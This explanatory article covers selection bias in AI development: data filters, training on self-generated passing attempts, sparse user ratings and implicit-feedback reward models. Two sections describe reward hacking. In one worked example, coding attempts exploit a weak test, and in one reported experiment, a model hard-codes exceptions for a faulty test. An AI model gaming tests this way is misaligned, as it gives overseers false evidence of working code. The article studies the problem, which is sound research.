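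The audit also had two linguistics students judge 500 sentences, and they would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. Their judgments are the relevant comparison if the target is all good text. The sample deliberately included extra sentences on which the filters disagreed with guardrails (models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs), so the figure may not hold for flagged text in general. All of the filters also missed 2,948 sentences that one guardrail classified as toxic or as harmful in how they represent people.

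### Training on a model's own successes

Developers often have a model attempt many problems, check the answers automatically, and train it on the attempts that pass. This selects on the outcome by design. But an attempt can pass for more than one reason, and the check doesn't record which.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a coding problem. Sixty are sound, and half of these pass. The other 40 exploit a weak test, for example by returning the expected answer without computing it, and 90% of these pass. The developer keeps the attempts that pass, 30 sound ones and 36 exploits, so the share of exploits rises from 40% to 54.5%. In the selection formula, the overall selected share is 0.66, so an exploit has a selection weight of 0.9/0.66, or 1.36. The method used in each attempt affects selection but is not recorded, like the branch in the loan archive.

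Each time the developer repeats the process, the odds of an exploit grow by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. The table assumes that each new model reproduces the mix of methods it was trained on and that neither method gets better at passing.

| Rounds of training | Attempts that exploit the test | Attempts that pass | Attempts that are sound and pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 66% | 30% |
| 1 | 54.5% | 71.8% | 22.7% |
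| 2 | 68.4% | 77.3% | 15.8% |
| 3 | 79.5% | 81.8% | 10.2% |

The pass rate improves every round while the rate of real solutions falls by two thirds.

Keeping only passes also changes the mix of problems. If a model passes 90% of its attempts at an easy problem and 10% at a hard one, the training set will have nine times as many examples of the easy one. This change in the mix is selection on inputs. Keeping the same number of passes for each problem corrects it, except for problems the model never solves, but doesn't change the share of exploits among each problem's passes.

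### Honest answers that taught cheating

In an experiment described in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), removing every exploit from the training set was not enough to avoid the problem. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing a special exception for the wrong one. When a prompt told it to pass the tests even if it had to do this, it wrote such an exception 28% of the time.

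The researchers then sampled ten answers per problem and used another model to discard the ones that cheated. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* used only 146 training answers, so the lead researcher could check many of them by hand, and removed two or three more. The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on these honest answers without the prompt that had encouraged cheating.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more often than the original. It cheated nearly as often as a model trained only on cheating answers with the encouraging prompt left in. But training on honest answers with that prompt left in reduced cheating.

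Their explanation is that training reinforced the reasoning the model wrote before each answer, as well as the code. In 50% of the honest answers the model mentioned the test cases, in 32% it said it intended to pass them, and in 20% it pointed out that one of them was wrong.

Selection alone can't explain the increase, because the researchers also filtered the answers in the version where cheating fell. The filter probably removed some of the suspicious reasoning. Suppose that, under the encouraging prompt, 60 of 100 answers reason about passing the tests and half of those cheat, while none of the other 40 do. Discarding the answers that cheat leaves 70, of which 30 contain this reasoning, so its share falls from 60% to 43%. If only 10% of answers would contain it without the prompt, its share of the training set is still more than four times as high. The prompt caused the excess, and a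 filter that judged only the final code could not remove all of it.

A commenter suggested that selection played a larger role. Some problems invite cheating more than others, so discarding the cheating answers might leave mostly problems where the model talks about passing the tests but has no good way to cheat. Sampling ten answers per problem weakens this explanation, because the model could often give at least one honest answer even to problems that invited cheating.

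Another possibility is that the answers carried hidden traits of GPT-4o-mini that only a similar model would pick up. To check, the researchers trained other models on the same answers. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated a lot to begin with. In every model, cheating was higher than after training with the prompt left in, so hidden traits can't be the whole explanation. The researchers agreed that training on the code without the reasoning would be a valuable way to show how much the reasoning matters, but they had not done it. They thought their mechanism was almost certainly not why leading models cheat. They had tested it only on these coding problems and a multiple-choice version of them.

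### Keeping a record of what was rejected

Filters and pass rules are programs, so a developer can rerun them, save the scores and store whatever they reject, which makes some of the earlier remedies practical. A filter with a fixed threshold gives rejected pages a selection probability of zero, so reweighting can't recover them. But a developer could keep a random 10% of rejected pages and count each one ten times. In the sexual health example, 28 of the 280 rejected plain answers would then represent all 280, and the plain share would return to 40%.

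This correction restores the original crawl, including the junk. If the target is all good pages instead, someone has to judge a sample of the rejected pages. In the dialect example, the filter rejected 595 pages, including 55 good ones in the dialect. A random sample of 100 rejected pages would contain about nine of these, enough to estimate that the filter keeps about 45% of good dialect pages. The developer could then change the filter or restore the good pages without the junk.

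The same is true of the coding attempts. Weighting each pass by the inverse of its method's pass rate turns the 30 sound attempts and 36 exploits that passed back into the original 60 and 40, but nobody wants a training set with 40% exploits. Removing the exploits or fixing the test would be better. The stored failures still help to find the problem. If someone labels the method in a sample of all the attempts, both passed and failed, a pass rate of 90% for exploits against 50% for sound work shows how weak the test is.

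Complete logs can't replace these labels. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning in which an automatic check supplies the reward. It shows that a record of every prompt, response and verdict, along with the model's parameters and gradients, doesn't help to detect which passing responses are exploits. As in the argument about the rival world, if different passing responses were truly correct but every verdict stayed the same, training would proceed in exactly the same way. The result assumes that the record contains no information about correctness except the check's verdicts, so it doesn't apply to a developer who has people read a sample of the responses.

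Bücker's result about loan scorecards suggests that shadow variables are unlikely to help with filters either, because a filter that scores quality well will use nearly everything that predicts quality.

### Ratings from users who choose to respond

Developers also learn from user feedback, but few users give it. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied a coding assistant used by Google's developers. Over nine weeks, 372 of them had about 6,300 conversations with it, totaling about 36,000 turns, and rated about 200 of those turns (0.6%) with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

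Users' next messages give more feedback, most of it negative. Nam and colleagues classified the sentiment of these messages with a language model and found that about 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also found that later messages in public chat logs often contain negative feedback and rarely positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that positive feedback makes up only 1.25% of user messages, and attributes this to satisfied users ending the conversation.

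This is a plausible reason to think responding depends on satisfaction, but the counts alone aren't proof, because an assistant that disappointed most of its users would produce similar logs. Nam and colleagues also included only people who had made more than 10 requests, so anyone who gave up sooner is missing.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) models ratings as missing not at random. Each topic has three unknowns: the share of satisfactory responses, how often satisfied users rate, and how often dissatisfied users rate. The data provide only two numbers, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, so many combinations of the three unknowns fit equally well.

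They tested several methods on about 10,000 responses that GPT-4 had already scored, counting a score of at least 7 out of 10 as satisfactory. The true share of satisfactory responses was 62.5%. They simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating on a bad response as on a good one, with the ratio varying by topic.

| Method | Estimated share | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ratings | 26.2% | 36 points |
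| Weighting by topic | 37.9% | 25 points |
| Response rates that depend on satisfaction, the same in all topics | 84.7% | 22 points |
| Response rates that depend on satisfaction and topic, weak assumptions | 30.0% | 32 points |
| The same, with prior information about response rates | 54.8% | 8 points |

Weighting by topic, which is reweighting by inputs, closed only about a third of the gap. In the last row, Morandi and Viswanathan assume that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond, allowing for some error in both figures. The 95% interval for that method runs from 37.6% to 72.0%. In 50 simulations, its intervals always contained the true share but were typically about 40 percentage points wide.

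The results depend on where the prior information comes from. Morandi and Viswanathan write that operators can read it from their own dashboards. For example, to convert a 5% thumbs-up rate and a 10% thumbs-down rate into the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users give feedback, they assume that about half of all responses are satisfactory. This gives feedback rates of 10% for satisfied users and 20% for dissatisfied ones. But when those rates are put back into the model, it divides the 5% thumbs-up rate by the 10% feedback rate and gives a satisfactory share of one half, which is what they assumed. They reply that the calculation is not circular because the prior is wide enough to allow for other shares. A wide prior makes the interval more likely to contain the true share, but it does less to correct the estimate. In their simulations the true share was always 62.5%, fairly close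 to one half, so we don't know how well the method would work if 90% of responses were good.

When dissatisfied users were no more likely to respond than satisfied ones, using the prior increased the error to 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the plain average and 0.2 for weighting by topic. Checking the fit to the ratings wouldn't have helped to choose a method, because a model that ignored satisfaction within topics predicted the ratings almost as well as the best one, even though its estimate was off by 26 points.

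### Learning preferences from what users do

Developers train reward models to predict which responses people prefer, then use the models' scores to train a language model. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on user actions such as copying a response. They assume that users copy a response only if they like it and are inclined to act. A response that nobody copied may therefore be bad, or it may be good but of a kind that people rarely copy, such as casual conversation.

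Their method jointly estimates the probability of liking and the probability of acting, assuming that the two are independent for a given prompt and response. This is an assumption of ignorable selection, but it is not enough to separate the two probabilities. For example, if users copy 20% of responses of some kind, they might like 20% and copy all of those, or like 80% and copy a quarter of them. The theorem that the method is unbiased assumes that its estimated probabilities are correct. In practice, the method has to rely on the form of its models to distinguish the two explanations.

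In simulations on three datasets, the method explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in true preferences, compared with 12%, 15% and 55% for treating every uncopied response as disliked. However, the simulated chance of acting depended on whether the user liked the response, not on the kind of request. This breaks the independence assumption, but harmlessly, because the simulated users never copy a response they dislike. More importantly, the simulation leaves out the differences between kinds of request that the method was designed to handle.

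Using paid raters avoids most of the non-response, but developers still choose whose ratings count. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. Removing them may be a correction if the target is the considered opinions of people who have them, but it is a selection bias if the target is the opinions of everyone who was asked.

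### What to do about silent users

A developer can change a filter or store the examples it rejects, but can't look up what users who left no rating thought. A language model could guess the missing ratings. However, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that models acting as judges often failed to detect the improvements that came from user feedback, even though models that received it resolved 9% to 32% more cases than those that did not. If judges miss what users notice, their guesses can't simply replace the missing ratings.

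Such guesses might still serve as shadow variables, as in the help-desk example. When Chen and colleagues compared several language models for this purpose, the highest rank correlation between a model's guesses and the true ratings was 0.35, which was enough to be useful. But another language model simulated which customers responded, so real customers could respond differently.

Bounds need fewer assumptions. If users give a thumbs-up on 5% of interactions and a thumbs-down on 10%, the satisfied share could be anywhere from 5% to 90%. If dissatisfied users are between one and six times as likely to respond as satisfied users, the odds identity narrows this range to between 33% and 75%.

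Developers can also randomly vary how insistently they ask for a rating, which creates an instrument. Suppose 2% of users respond to a small button and 30% of those are satisfied, while 40% respond to a message that covers the screen and 55% of those are satisfied. The difference in satisfaction would show that responding depends on satisfaction. The higher response rate would also raise the lower bound on overall satisfaction to 22%, the share of all users shown the message who said they were satisfied. The upper bound would be 82%, because the 60% who didn't respond might all be satisfied. This works only if the message doesn't annoy people enough to change their opinion of the response.
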